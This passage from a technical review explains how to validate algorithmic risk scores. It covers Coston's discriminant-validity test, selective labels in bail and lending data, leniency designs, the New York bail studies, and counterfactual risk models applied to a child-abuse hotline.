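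1. Calibrate the score separately for each outcome. Using data set aside for this purpose, fit a curve that turns the score into a probability of high grades, another that turns it into a probability of being a man, and so on.
2. For each person, calculate the loss on each outcome. With log loss, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Rank each person's losses from lowest to highest, and note the rank of the impermissible proxy.
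4. Average that rank over everyone, and compare it with the average expected by chance.

The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible ones. The test represents this by treating each person's losses as interchangeable, so with M permissible proxies the expected average rank is (M + 2)/2. The test gets a p-value by repeatedly shuffling each person's losses and counting how often the shuffled average rank is at least as high as the real one. The model passes if this happens less than 5% of the time.

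When there is only one permissible proxy, the test subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person. It then ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

This invented example has two permissible proxies and four students. Each cell gives the probability of what actually happened, with the loss in brackets.

| Student | High grades or not | Passed the bar exam or not | Gender | Rank of gender |
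| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 (0.36) | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.52 (0.65) | 3 |
| 2 | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.73) | 3 |
| 3 | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.65) | 2 |
| 4 | 0.65 (0.43) | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.48 (0.73) | 3 |

Gender's average rank is 2.75, compared with 2 expected by chance. Four students with three possible ranks each make 81 equally likely combinations, and 5 of them average 2.75 or more. The p-value is therefore 5/81, or 0.06, so the model doesn't pass. If the same pattern were repeated across eight students, the p-value would be 45/6,561, or 0.007, and the model would pass easily.

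This is why Coston calls a failed test inconclusive. The model may really be predicting gender, or the sample may be too small to show that it isn't. A model with the fault will rarely pass the test, but that doesn't mean a model that fails probably has the fault.

### Law-school admissions

Coston first applied the test to records of American law students. She trained three models to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using only admissions-test scores and undergraduate grades. The first was an ordinary logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second model predicts a sensitive attribute from the first model's internal representation of each student, and the first model is trained to make this difficult. The attribute was race in one and gender in the other. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and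 passing the bar exam.

The models' scores had these correlations with each outcome:

| Model | First-year grades | Final grades | Bar exam | Race | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Adversary for race | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Adversary for gender | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The model with a race adversary and the logistic regression both failed Coston's test for race, with p-values close to 1, although the adversary model seems to have solved the problem when judged by its correlations. In the logistic regression, race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students. The logistic regression and the model with a gender adversary both passed the test for gender.

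The logistic regression and the model with a race adversary both failed the test for race after calibration, but would have passed without it. Coston explains that their raw predictions centred on 50%, the share of students with above-median grades, while 93% of the students were white. The raw predictions were therefore poor estimates of race, even though rescaling them recovered information about it. She concludes that adversarial training did not establish discriminant validity.

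The problem with this conclusion is that a lopsided outcome is easier to predict, even after calibration adjusts the score to each outcome's frequency. Suppose the score were a random number. Calibrating it to predict race would give every student a 93% chance of being white, with a loss of only 0.07 for each white student. Calibrating it to predict above-median grades would give every student a 50% chance, with a loss of 0.69. Random numbers would therefore predict race better than grades for the 93% of students who are white, and would fail the test even though they contain no information about race.

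Coston's appendix contains a real case of this. She repeated the test with family income, where about 8% of students were in the top category. The score barely predicted income. Its AUC, the chance that it ranked a random high-income student above a random other student, was 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUC for final grades was 0.65. Even so, the loss was lower for income than for final grades for 92% of students, so the model failed the test.

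AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, so it helps interpret the results on race. For the logistic regression, the AUC was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible proxies, which is strong evidence, even without the test, that the score tracks race better than success. With the race adversary, the AUC for race fell to 0.64, while the AUCs for the permissible proxies ranged from 0.60 to 0.65. Adversarial training had removed much of the racial signal and reduced accuracy somewhat, leaving a score that predicted race about as well as it predicted success. The passes for gender look sound, because the AUC for gender was close to 0.5.

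### Predicting re-arrest

The second application was to COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, which Coston used only for illustration because she considers it a poor measure of offending. The two impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. Coston does not object to age as an input, but wants to know whether the score captures any risk beyond youth.

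The scores failed the test for age, with a p-value close to 1. Here too, imbalance in the outcome may partly explain the result, since only a third of even the highest-scoring tenth of defendants were under 25. But the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age, so the doubt about the score is reasonable.

For race, the p-value was 0.0255, which would have passed at the 5% level if it were the only test. But running two tests gives a model two chances to pass by luck, so Coston used a correction that required the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025, and the scores missed that threshold by 0.0005. An appendix lists what appears to be the same comparison as a clear pass, so this result deserves little weight.

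Coston notes that a score could pass because it predicts re-arrest well, even if re-arrest is a bad proxy for crime. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the tool on all defendants. She warns developers against adjusting a failed model until it passes. She says they should first collect more data and, if the model still fails, reconsider what they are trying to predict and whether they should predict it.

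### What counts as passing

Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is always a matter of degree. Critics can fairly object that this lets people reach whatever verdict they like, and the disagreement over teacher scores supports their objection. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues found that researchers agreed on the scores' year-to-year correlations but disagreed about whether those correlations were good enough for decisions about teachers' jobs.

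The standard for a measure should depend on its use. A score with a reliability of 0.41 can help researchers compare large groups of teachers or help a principal decide whose lessons to visit first, but it is a poor basis for firing someone. A district could at least write down in advance how reliable a score must be for each purpose and what it would accept as evidence of failure.

The pass mark in Coston's test limits the risk of a false pass, but it doesn't require a model to predict the permissible proxies much better than the impermissible one. In a large enough sample, a model could pass by predicting grades only slightly better than it predicts gender. Somebody also has to decide which proxies are permissible, and the test assumes that these reflect the target outcome better than the impermissible one does.

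So a model that passes may still not predict its real target, as Coston acknowledges. In the earlier example, a model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, but equally needy patients cost less in group B. If high cost is the permissible proxy and group membership the impermissible one, the model passes because it has almost no loss on cost. Patients in group B still have to be sicker to get a place. Obermeyer and colleagues found the real tool's fault by comparing its scores with how ill the patients turned out to be, which Jacobs and Wallach class as a check of predictive validity.

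## Outcomes that earlier decisions kept from being recorded

Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because the hospital had records of illness for patients at every score. A court learns whether a defendant comes back only if a judge releases that person before trial, so it has no record of what the defendants it jails would have done. Court records have selective labels, because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes they contain.

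Garg, Balachandar and Pierson describe the same problem in lending and in medicine, where a hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test. In both, the builders want predictions for everyone but have outcomes for only some people. Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues set out this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A final test on held-back cases also leaves out the people whose outcomes were never recorded.

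### How much the records leave open

Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants and release 600, of whom 90 commit an offence before trial. The rate among released defendants is 15%. The rate for all 1,000 is

P(offend) = P(offend | released) × P(released) + P(offend | detained) × P(detained)

where P(offend | detained) is the share of detained people who would have offended if released. The records supply every other term. If none of the 400 detained people would have offended, the overall rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. If all of them would have, it is 490 in 1,000, or 49%. Without further assumptions, nobody can narrow this range. Its width of 40 percentage points is simply the share of people detained, so a million more cases with the same release rate would leave it as wide as before.

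Comparisons between groups are even less certain. Suppose those 1,000 people are group B, and that judges release 800 of 1,000 people in group A, of whom 120 offend. The rate among released people is 15% in both groups, which looks like equal risk. But group A's overall rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%, so group B's could be anywhere from 23 points below it to 37 points above it.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

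One remedy is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded features. This assumption is correct if judges used only those features, or if any other information they used was unrelated to risk. Statisticians call it "missing at random" or "selection on observables". *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, objects that the assumption ignores unobservables, the facts that judges saw but the data don't contain.

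*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with gang tattoos. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, but 40 have tattoos that the judge can see. The judge jails those 40 and releases the other 60, of whom 6 offend. A model that fills in the missing outcomes using the released defendants' 10% rate would predict 10 offences if all 100 were released. If 24 of the tattooed defendants would have offended, the true number is 30.

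The size and direction of the error depend on how well judges use what they see. If the tattoos were unrelated to crime, the filled-in rate would be right. If judges were jailing harmless people out of prejudice, the rate would be too high.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some corrections for missing outcomes fail even when no relevant factor is missing from the data. For example, a statistician can't make up for the missing outcomes of detained defendants by giving extra weight to similar people who were released if judges never release that kind of defendant.

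The paper's own remedy uses agreement among experts. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the method fills in a bad outcome where several decision-makers would consistently reject a case. The assumption hardest to defend is that experts who agree are right. Loan officers who all avoid the same neighbourhood also agree, and this method would turn their shared prejudice into labels.

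Knowledge from outside the data can help too. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients for a disease and 30 test positive. On these figures alone, the share of patients with the disease could be anywhere from 3% to 83%. If a health survey shows that 5% of similar people have it, then 50 of the 1,000 are ill, including 20 of the 800 whom nobody tested. This estimate is only sound if the survey's figure applies to this hospital's patients. We also can't tell from the survey which 20 are ill, so a model needs a further assumption, such as that doctors mostly test the patients at highest risk. For bail, there is no survey of what jailed people would have done if released.

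### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts have another source of information, because some judges release more people than others. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for researchers, explains how to use these differences. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so differences in what happens later must come from the judges. To attribute them to the release decision, researchers also have to assume that judges affect outcomes only through that decision.

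Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, which they call contraction, uses these differences to test a model without filling in any outcomes. It works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Take the cases of a lenient judge who saw 1,000 defendants and released 900, of whom 135 offended.
2. Rank those 900 people by the model's prediction of their risk.
3. Pretend to detain the 100 with the highest predictions. This leaves 800 released, as many as a strict judge released from 1,000 similar defendants.
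4. Count the offences committed by the remaining 800, and compare them with the offences committed by the people the strict judge released.

If 45 of the 100 people in step 3 had offended, 90 offences remain. If the 800 people the strict judge released committed 108 offences, the model made better choices than the judge did about whom else to jail. All these outcomes are on record because the method only adds people to those jailed and never releases anyone a judge detained.

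For the same reason, contraction can't test a model that would release people whom the lenient judge jailed. Those 100 people stay in jail throughout, so the result reflects the lenient judge's choices as well as the model's. The hardest assumption to defend is that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using unrecorded information. If they are better, their skill makes the model look better than it is.

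### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases reached a bail decision. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the model predicted missed court dates. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The researchers trained the model on the defendants whom judges had released among 443,751 cases, and tested it on another 110,938 cases.

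Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. If judges had released everyone, the share missing a court date could have been anywhere from 11% (if none of the detained defendants missed one) to 38% (if all of them did).

Judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. Judges might have released them because they were reluctant to jail anyone, not because they misjudged the risk. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released about 61%.

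Judges ranked defendants differently from the model. If they had ranked them the same way, stricter judges would have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth. The model would have chosen all of these from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' extra detentions came from that group. The second fifth had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. Jailing the same number of extra defendants in the model's order would have cut missed dates by 20.1%.

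The researchers also tested the assumption that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting unrecorded danger signs. They trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had been better, the predictions would have been too low, but they matched what happened. This is good evidence for contraction, though the test doesn't cover people whom every judge jailed.

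The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the model makes every decision, including releasing some people whom judges jailed. The model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These figures assume that judges would always follow the model. They also rely on filled-in outcomes for people whom judges jailed, although most of the reduction in missed dates comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes were recorded.

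To see how much the filled-in outcomes matter, Kleinberg and colleagues applied larger and larger multipliers to the risk of people whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed, until all of them were assumed to miss court. Even then, the model reduced missed dates by roughly 14% and jailing by roughly 19%, which is 58% and 44% of the original reductions. The paper calls this the worst case, but it isn't quite, because it still assumes that people whom only the stricter judges jailed would have behaved like released people with the same predicted risk.

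A further test suggests that judges' extra information does little to improve their decisions. The researchers trained another model to predict a judge's decision from the recorded features alone. Jailing defendants in order, starting with those this model rated most likely to be jailed, cut missed court dates by the same 9.9% with 4.7% more defendants in jail, instead of the judges' 6.6%. On average, then, whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse.

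Other evidence suggests that judges make mistakes, though fewer judges may do so than these averages imply. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties. The model reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by 18.8% at the same release rate. But those data don't identify the judges, so this result depends more on the filled-in outcomes.

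### What else judges may care about

A model can predict missed court dates better than judges and still make worse decisions, if judges rightly care about other things too. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. A judge who releases a defendant likely to miss court may be trying to save that person's job, or may think someone else is more dangerous.

They could check some of these possibilities. Choosing whom to jail by the risk of a missed court date would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%, though the evidence on policing shows that re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the judges. Capping the number of Black and Hispanic defendants jailed at the judges' level preserved almost all of the improvement. The result also changed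 little when they made the model match the city's release rate in each three-month period, in case judges had released people because jails were full.

The data didn't include defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the advice. This is weak evidence, because judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

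The assumption that the comparison leaves out nothing important is easier to defend for bail than for most decisions, because the law gives the judge a narrow task. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against using the same argument for sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

### A race-blind model and equally risky defendants

Researchers can also use leniency designs to find out whether a model treats equally risky people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 New York cases with white or Black defendants, divided among 268 judges. They trained a model much like Kleinberg's, without race as a feature, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual release rate. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again.

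They wanted to compare white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning what each would do if released. Their measure is

Δ = (1 − μ) × (T_white − T_Black) + μ × (F_white − F_Black)

Here μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. The model recommends release for a share T of a group's defendants who would not commit misconduct and a share F of those who would.

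If a judge released everyone, all the outcomes would be on record and this would be easy to calculate. No judge does, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from judges who release different shares of defendants. For example, if misconduct among released defendants is 20% for judges who release 70% of people, 23% for those who release 80% and 26% for those who release 90%, a straight line through these points gives 29% for a judge who releases everyone. The researchers drew separate lines for white and Black defendants. They used the same method to estimate how often the model recommended release for people who would commit misconduct.

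They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference accounted for about three-quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations, even though the model, like the health-cost tool, didn't use race.

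Most of the gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. The published estimates imply that the model recommended release for about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would behave well, the figures were about 85% and 83%, and the difference was statistically clear only when the researchers set the model to release fewer people. So at the city's usual release rate, the gap mainly reflects greater leniency toward white defendants who would commit misconduct, and much less the detention of Black defendants who would behave well.

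Selective labels mattered little for this measure. A simple calculation using only released defendants gave a gap 1.2 points smaller, but Arnold and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes to learn that the difference was small.

The hardest assumption to defend is how the line continues beyond the most lenient judges. Straight and curved lines gave similar gaps, between 7.9 and 8.6 points, but all of these estimates could be wrong if the few people whom almost every judge jails are far more dangerous than the rest.

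### Bounds that need no line

Random assignment can narrow the range of possible rates even without extrapolation. In the first example, judges released 600 of 1,000 people and 90 offended, so the overall rate was between 9% and 49%. Suppose random assignment gives a more lenient judge a similar caseload, and that judge releases 900 of 1,000 people, of whom 180 offend. The overall rate for that caseload is between 18% and 28%, and because the two caseloads are alike, the same range applies to the first.

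*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) develops this approach and applies it to racial disparity in the New York judges' own decisions. Arnold and colleagues had measured that disparity in related work by extrapolating. The bounds were only moderately wider than the range of the extrapolated estimates, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The finding that judges treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the line used to extrapolate.

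It also does not depend on monotonicity, an assumption in many leniency studies that anyone released by a strict judge would also be released by every more lenient judge. The assumption implies that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their threshold for release. Statistical tests often reject it, and panels of judges ruling on the same cases provide direct evidence against it.

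Kolesár and colleagues also considered a more realistic reform, in which the stricter 90% of judges have to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Random assignment alone revealed nothing about how the newly released people would behave, because the stricter judges might choose only defendants whom no judge had released before. To get a useful answer, the researchers had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, which they set using data from judicial panels. That limit is the hardest part to defend, because judges on a panel may influence one another and may not resemble New York's bail judges.

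Even the simpler bounds assume that judges affect outcomes only by releasing or detaining people. In New York, judges also set bail amounts, and 14.4% of defendants got out by paying bail. Someone who would lose a large deposit by missing court has more reason to come back, so two judges who release the same person on different bail amounts may see different outcomes.

### Removing the disparity

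Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, go on from measuring the disparity to removing it. Their method applies to models that add up weighted features, as most bail tools do. For each feature, they estimate

feature = a + Γ × Black + ψ × misconduct potential + error

where Γ is the difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They then subtract Γ from that feature for every Black defendant and train the model on the adjusted features.

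Suppose Black defendants have 0.4 more past convictions on average than white defendants who pose the same risk, perhaps because police watched them more closely. If the model adds 5 points to the risk score for each conviction, this raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 2 points. The adjustment removes this difference by subtracting 0.4 from each Black defendant's conviction count, so two convictions count as 1.6.

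Misconduct potential is unknown for anyone in jail, so the researchers again extrapolated across judges to estimate the averages they needed. A conventional model, trained on 12 features of released defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new model removed this gap and reduced average squared error by 12.1%.

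Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which reduced the error by about 12.5%. Adjusting the features to remove the disparity then increased the error slightly. The accuracy figures depend on the extrapolation, which the researchers used both to train the new model and to estimate its error among people who were not released. If the extrapolation is wrong, the reported improvement could be wrong too.

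The results also give some reason to doubt that judges' extra information is mostly noise. The conventional model predicted misconduct by 31% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants, below the 34.6% and 43.6% the researchers had earlier extrapolated from nearly the same data. If the extrapolation is right, detained people were riskier than released people with similar records. Part of the gap may arise because this model had only 12 features, while Kleinberg's had around 50, so some of what the judges knew may have been in the court's files but not in the model.

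A court might have trouble adopting the new model because it treats Black and white defendants with the same record differently, which could count as unlawful unequal treatment. The conventional model could also be unlawful, because it gives different scores to people who pose the same risk. Arnold and colleagues say the law is unclear. They also found that making the adjustment using only data on released defendants removed nearly all the disparity, which could help courts that don't assign judges at random.

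### Is there a fairer model that is just as accurate?

American employment law can require a company to replace a selection method if another would serve its needs with less harm to a protected group. Whether such an alternative exists depends on the fairness-accuracy frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model could be more accurate for one group, or have a smaller gap between groups, without being worse in another respect. When earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded, a problem called selective labels, nobody knows exactly where the current model stands or where the frontier is.

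Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that incomplete records are sometimes enough to tell whether another model does better than the current one. They assume that the current model's prediction was right wherever an outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favourable to that model. If another model still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

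For example, suppose a model rates 100 similar defendants as high-risk. Judges released 60 of them, of whom 6 offended, and jailed the other 40. Even if all 40 would have offended, the model is wrong about 54 people, while rating everyone low-risk would be wrong about only 46. Changing the rating to low-risk would therefore improve accuracy whatever the jailed defendants would have done. If judges had instead released only 40 people, of whom 4 offended, and all 60 jailed defendants would have offended, the model would be wrong about 36 people and the low-risk rating about 64. In that case, we could not tell from the records which rating was more accurate.

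A full comparison must also check accuracy for each group and the gap between them. When a current model fails the test, Liu and colleagues show how to build a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They haven't yet applied the method to real data.

The result holds only when accuracy means the share of correct yes-or-no predictions and fairness means that the model selects equal shares of both groups. This measure of accuracy counts jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one as equally bad, and this measure of fairness doesn't account for any difference in risk between the groups. The method also needs some recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of person. For other measures, Liu and colleagues have to assume that outcomes are missing at random, which is hard to defend when judges can see things like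 the tattoos.

### Fairness over time

A lender that keeps updating its model faces the problem repeatedly, because each round of decisions determines which outcomes it can learn from next. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted applicants don't guarantee equal results among all applicants. For example, one common standard requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy people from each group. A lender that checks this using only the people it accepted will always pass, because everyone creditworthy in that data was accepted, making the share 100% in each group.

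Predicting the missing outcomes creates a different problem. If fairness means that the same share of each group would repay, then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of each group that the lender rejects, and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among the rejected people. Suppose the lender rejects half of group 1 and overstates their repayment by 10 percentage points, and rejects a fifth of group 0 and overstates theirs by 5. The measured gap is then off by 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 4 points. A program rewarded for shrinking the measured gap could do so by changing whom it rejects, without narrowing the true gap at all.

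Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the measured gap and the estimated error in it. If each is at most half the largest gap the lender will accept, the true gap can't exceed that maximum. Their program also accepts some applicants partly to learn their outcomes. In partly simulated tests, its results were close to those of a version that had data on every outcome.

The method assumes that among applicants with the same recorded features and group, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. This is reasonable if the lender's own program makes every decision, because the program uses only that information. It is much harder to defend for old records of decisions by loan officers who met the applicants. A lender can also choose to risk some money on borrowers it is unsure about, but a court that released defendants to improve its data would be risking other people's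 safety.

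## Outcomes that the decision itself changes

A college that supports struggling students learns what happened to each of them, unlike a lender that turns applicants away. But the college's support has changed some of the outcomes it records.

Suppose a college has two groups of 100 students. In the first group, 50% would drop out without support and 25% with it. The college supports 80 of these students, and 20 of them drop out. Another 10 drop out among the 20 without support, so the records show a dropout rate of 30%. The college has never supported anyone in the second group, where 35% drop out. A model trained on these records ranks the second group as needier, although the first group is at much higher risk without support.

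If the college follows this ranking and moves all 80 places to the second group, half of the first group will drop out. Even if support also halves the risk in the second group, 21 of its students will drop out, and the total will rise from 65 to 71. A model trained on the new records would then rank the first group as needier, and the college would move the support back if it followed that ranking.

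### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is a student's outcome with support, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The records contain only one of the two for each student, and the other is a counterfactual outcome. A standard model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for students with features X. This average depends on how often the college supported such students in the past. To find out who needs support, the college should instead estimate E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome for such students without support.

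Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, call a model that does this a counterfactual risk model. Write D = 1 if a person got help and D = 0 if not. Three assumptions then make it possible to learn about Y(0) from ordinary records:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision actually taken, so Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0), and helping one person doesn't affect another. This fails if a tutor who takes on one student has less time for the rest.
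- Exchangeability: among people with the same recorded features, those who got help would on average have fared like the others without it. This is the "missing at random" assumption from the bail studies, and it rules out hidden confounders, meaning unobservables that affected both the decision and the outcome.
- Positivity: every kind of person had some chance of getting no help. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, because nobody needs a risk score for those.

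Under these assumptions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

so the builders can train the model only on people who got no help. In the example, 10 of the 20 unsupported students in the first group dropped out, so the model predicts 50% for that group and 35% for the second, which is the right order.

### Testing predictions of something that didn't happen

Testing a counterfactual risk model is harder than training it. If the model correctly predicts that a student would drop out without support, and support then keeps the student at college, the prediction looks wrong when checked against the records. Testing only on students who received no support uses the right outcome, but those students may differ from the rest.

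Coston and colleagues instead estimate an outcome without help for every person:

φᵢ = ŝ₀(xᵢ) + [(1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − π̂(xᵢ))] · (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(xᵢ))

Here ŝ₀(xᵢ) is the counterfactual model's prediction for person i, and π̂(xᵢ) is the estimated chance that someone with those features gets help. For a person who got help, the second term is zero and φᵢ is the prediction. For a person who didn't, the second term adds the model's error, scaled up so that it also represents similar people who did get help. The average of φ estimates how common the bad outcome would be if nobody were helped.

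For example, suppose the model wrongly predicts a 40% risk for everyone in the first group. Each unsupported student had a one-in-five chance of going without support, so each counts five times. Ten of them dropped out, while the model predicted eight, so the correction is 5 × (10 − 8) = 10 students. This raises the estimate from 40 dropouts to 50, which is correct. Now suppose the model is right, but the college wrongly estimates the chance of going unsupported as one in four. The correction is 4 × (10 − 10) = 0, and the estimate is still 50. If both are wrong, the estimate is 48. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the model or the estimated chance of going unsupported is right.

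The same quantity gives the usual measures of performance. Recall is the share of people with the bad outcome whom a model flags. Its counterfactual version is

recall = Σ Ŷᵢφᵢ / Σ φᵢ

where Ŷᵢ is 1 if the model under test flags person i and 0 otherwise.

### Calls to a child-abuse hotline

Coston and colleagues applied this to more than 30,000 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which calls to investigate, and an investigation can lead to services that make a child safer. The models predicted whether someone would call about the family again within six months. Earlier tools had predicted whether the county would place the child outside the home, but placement happens only after an investigation, so the records can't show what the risk would be without one.

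The researchers trained a standard model on all the calls and a counterfactual model on the calls that the county hadn't investigated. The standard model looked better when they tested both against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equally good on uninvestigated calls. In the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the standard model underestimated risk.

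The choice of test also changed the conclusion about race. The counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated across racial groups when it was tested against recorded outcomes, because the county was more likely to investigate calls about Black families and investigations reduced the number of later calls. The model was well calibrated for both Black and White families in the doubly robust test.

That test isn't neutral, because for investigated families it relies on the counterfactual model's own predictions. The researchers therefore also checked whether the scores agreed with social workers' later decisions. If social workers judge risk with some accuracy, families whose children they placed elsewhere should have the highest scores, followed by families offered services, families only investigated and families whose calls were screened out. The counterfactual model's scores followed this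 order. The standard model gave high scores to more of the screened-out families than of any other group.

The county investigates about half of its calls. If each model flagged half, the counterfactual model would flag 73% of the cases that ended in placement. The standard model would flag about 50%, no better than choosing calls at random. The AUC for placement was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48 for the standard model.

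These results show that ignoring past help can make a model useless for finding the children whom workers considered most at risk. They are weaker evidence that the counterfactual model finds the children in most danger, because a model could do well on this check by reproducing the workers' judgement, including its mistakes.

### Fairness measured against the wrong outcome

Past help can also distort fairness measures. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors students who are likely to fail an exam. The tutoring always works, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 50 boys and 50 girls, 10 of each would fail without a tutor, and a perfect model flags exactly those 20. The school tutors eight of the flagged boys, and they pass. In the records, 8 of the 48 boys who passed (17%) look like false alarms, compared with none of the 40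 girls who passed. But those eight boys would have failed without tutoring, so the counterfactual false-alarm rate, which is the share flagged among students who would have passed without a tutor, is zero for both sexes.

Equalized odds is a common fairness standard that requires a model to have the same rates of false alarms and missed cases in each group. Coston and colleagues prove that a model that meets this standard on recorded outcomes also meets it on Y(0) only if a further balance condition holds. The condition holds, for example, if the groups match in their risks with help, their risks without help, and their chance of getting help at each level of risk, and the model treats them alike. They think this is unlikely in practice, especially where agencies intervene more often in the lives of some racial groups.

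They used simulated data to show what can go wrong. Both groups had a 40% risk of the bad outcome without help, and help cut anyone's risk by nine-tenths, but 71% of one group got help and only 40% of the other. The researchers then applied a standard technique that adjusts scores to equalize the groups' error rates in the records. The rates below are calculated from the scores themselves. The missed-case rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people with the bad outcome, and the false-alarm rate is the average score among everyone else.

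| Error rate | Often helped, before | Less often helped, before | Often helped, after | Less often helped, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed cases, by the records | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Missed cases, without help | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False alarms, by the records | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| False alarms, without help | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The adjustment eliminated a gap of 0.02 between the groups in the recorded rate of missed cases but created a gap of 0.06 in the counterfactual rate. It made the model worse at finding people who needed help in both groups, especially in the group that had received less help. This shows that such an adjustment can backfire, but not how often. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment on the hotline data because the recorded rates there were already similar across races.

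### Help that changes the measurement

The hotline study used a second call as its outcome, which is only a proxy for harm to a child. If help also affects how well a proxy tracks the target outcome, a counterfactual model of the proxy will still mispredict that outcome.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe this with a separate pair of error rates for each decision:

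recorded rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

Here α is the false-positive rate, the chance that the proxy wrongly indicates the outcome, and β is the false-negative rate, the chance that the proxy misses it. Both rates differ between people who got help and people who didn't.

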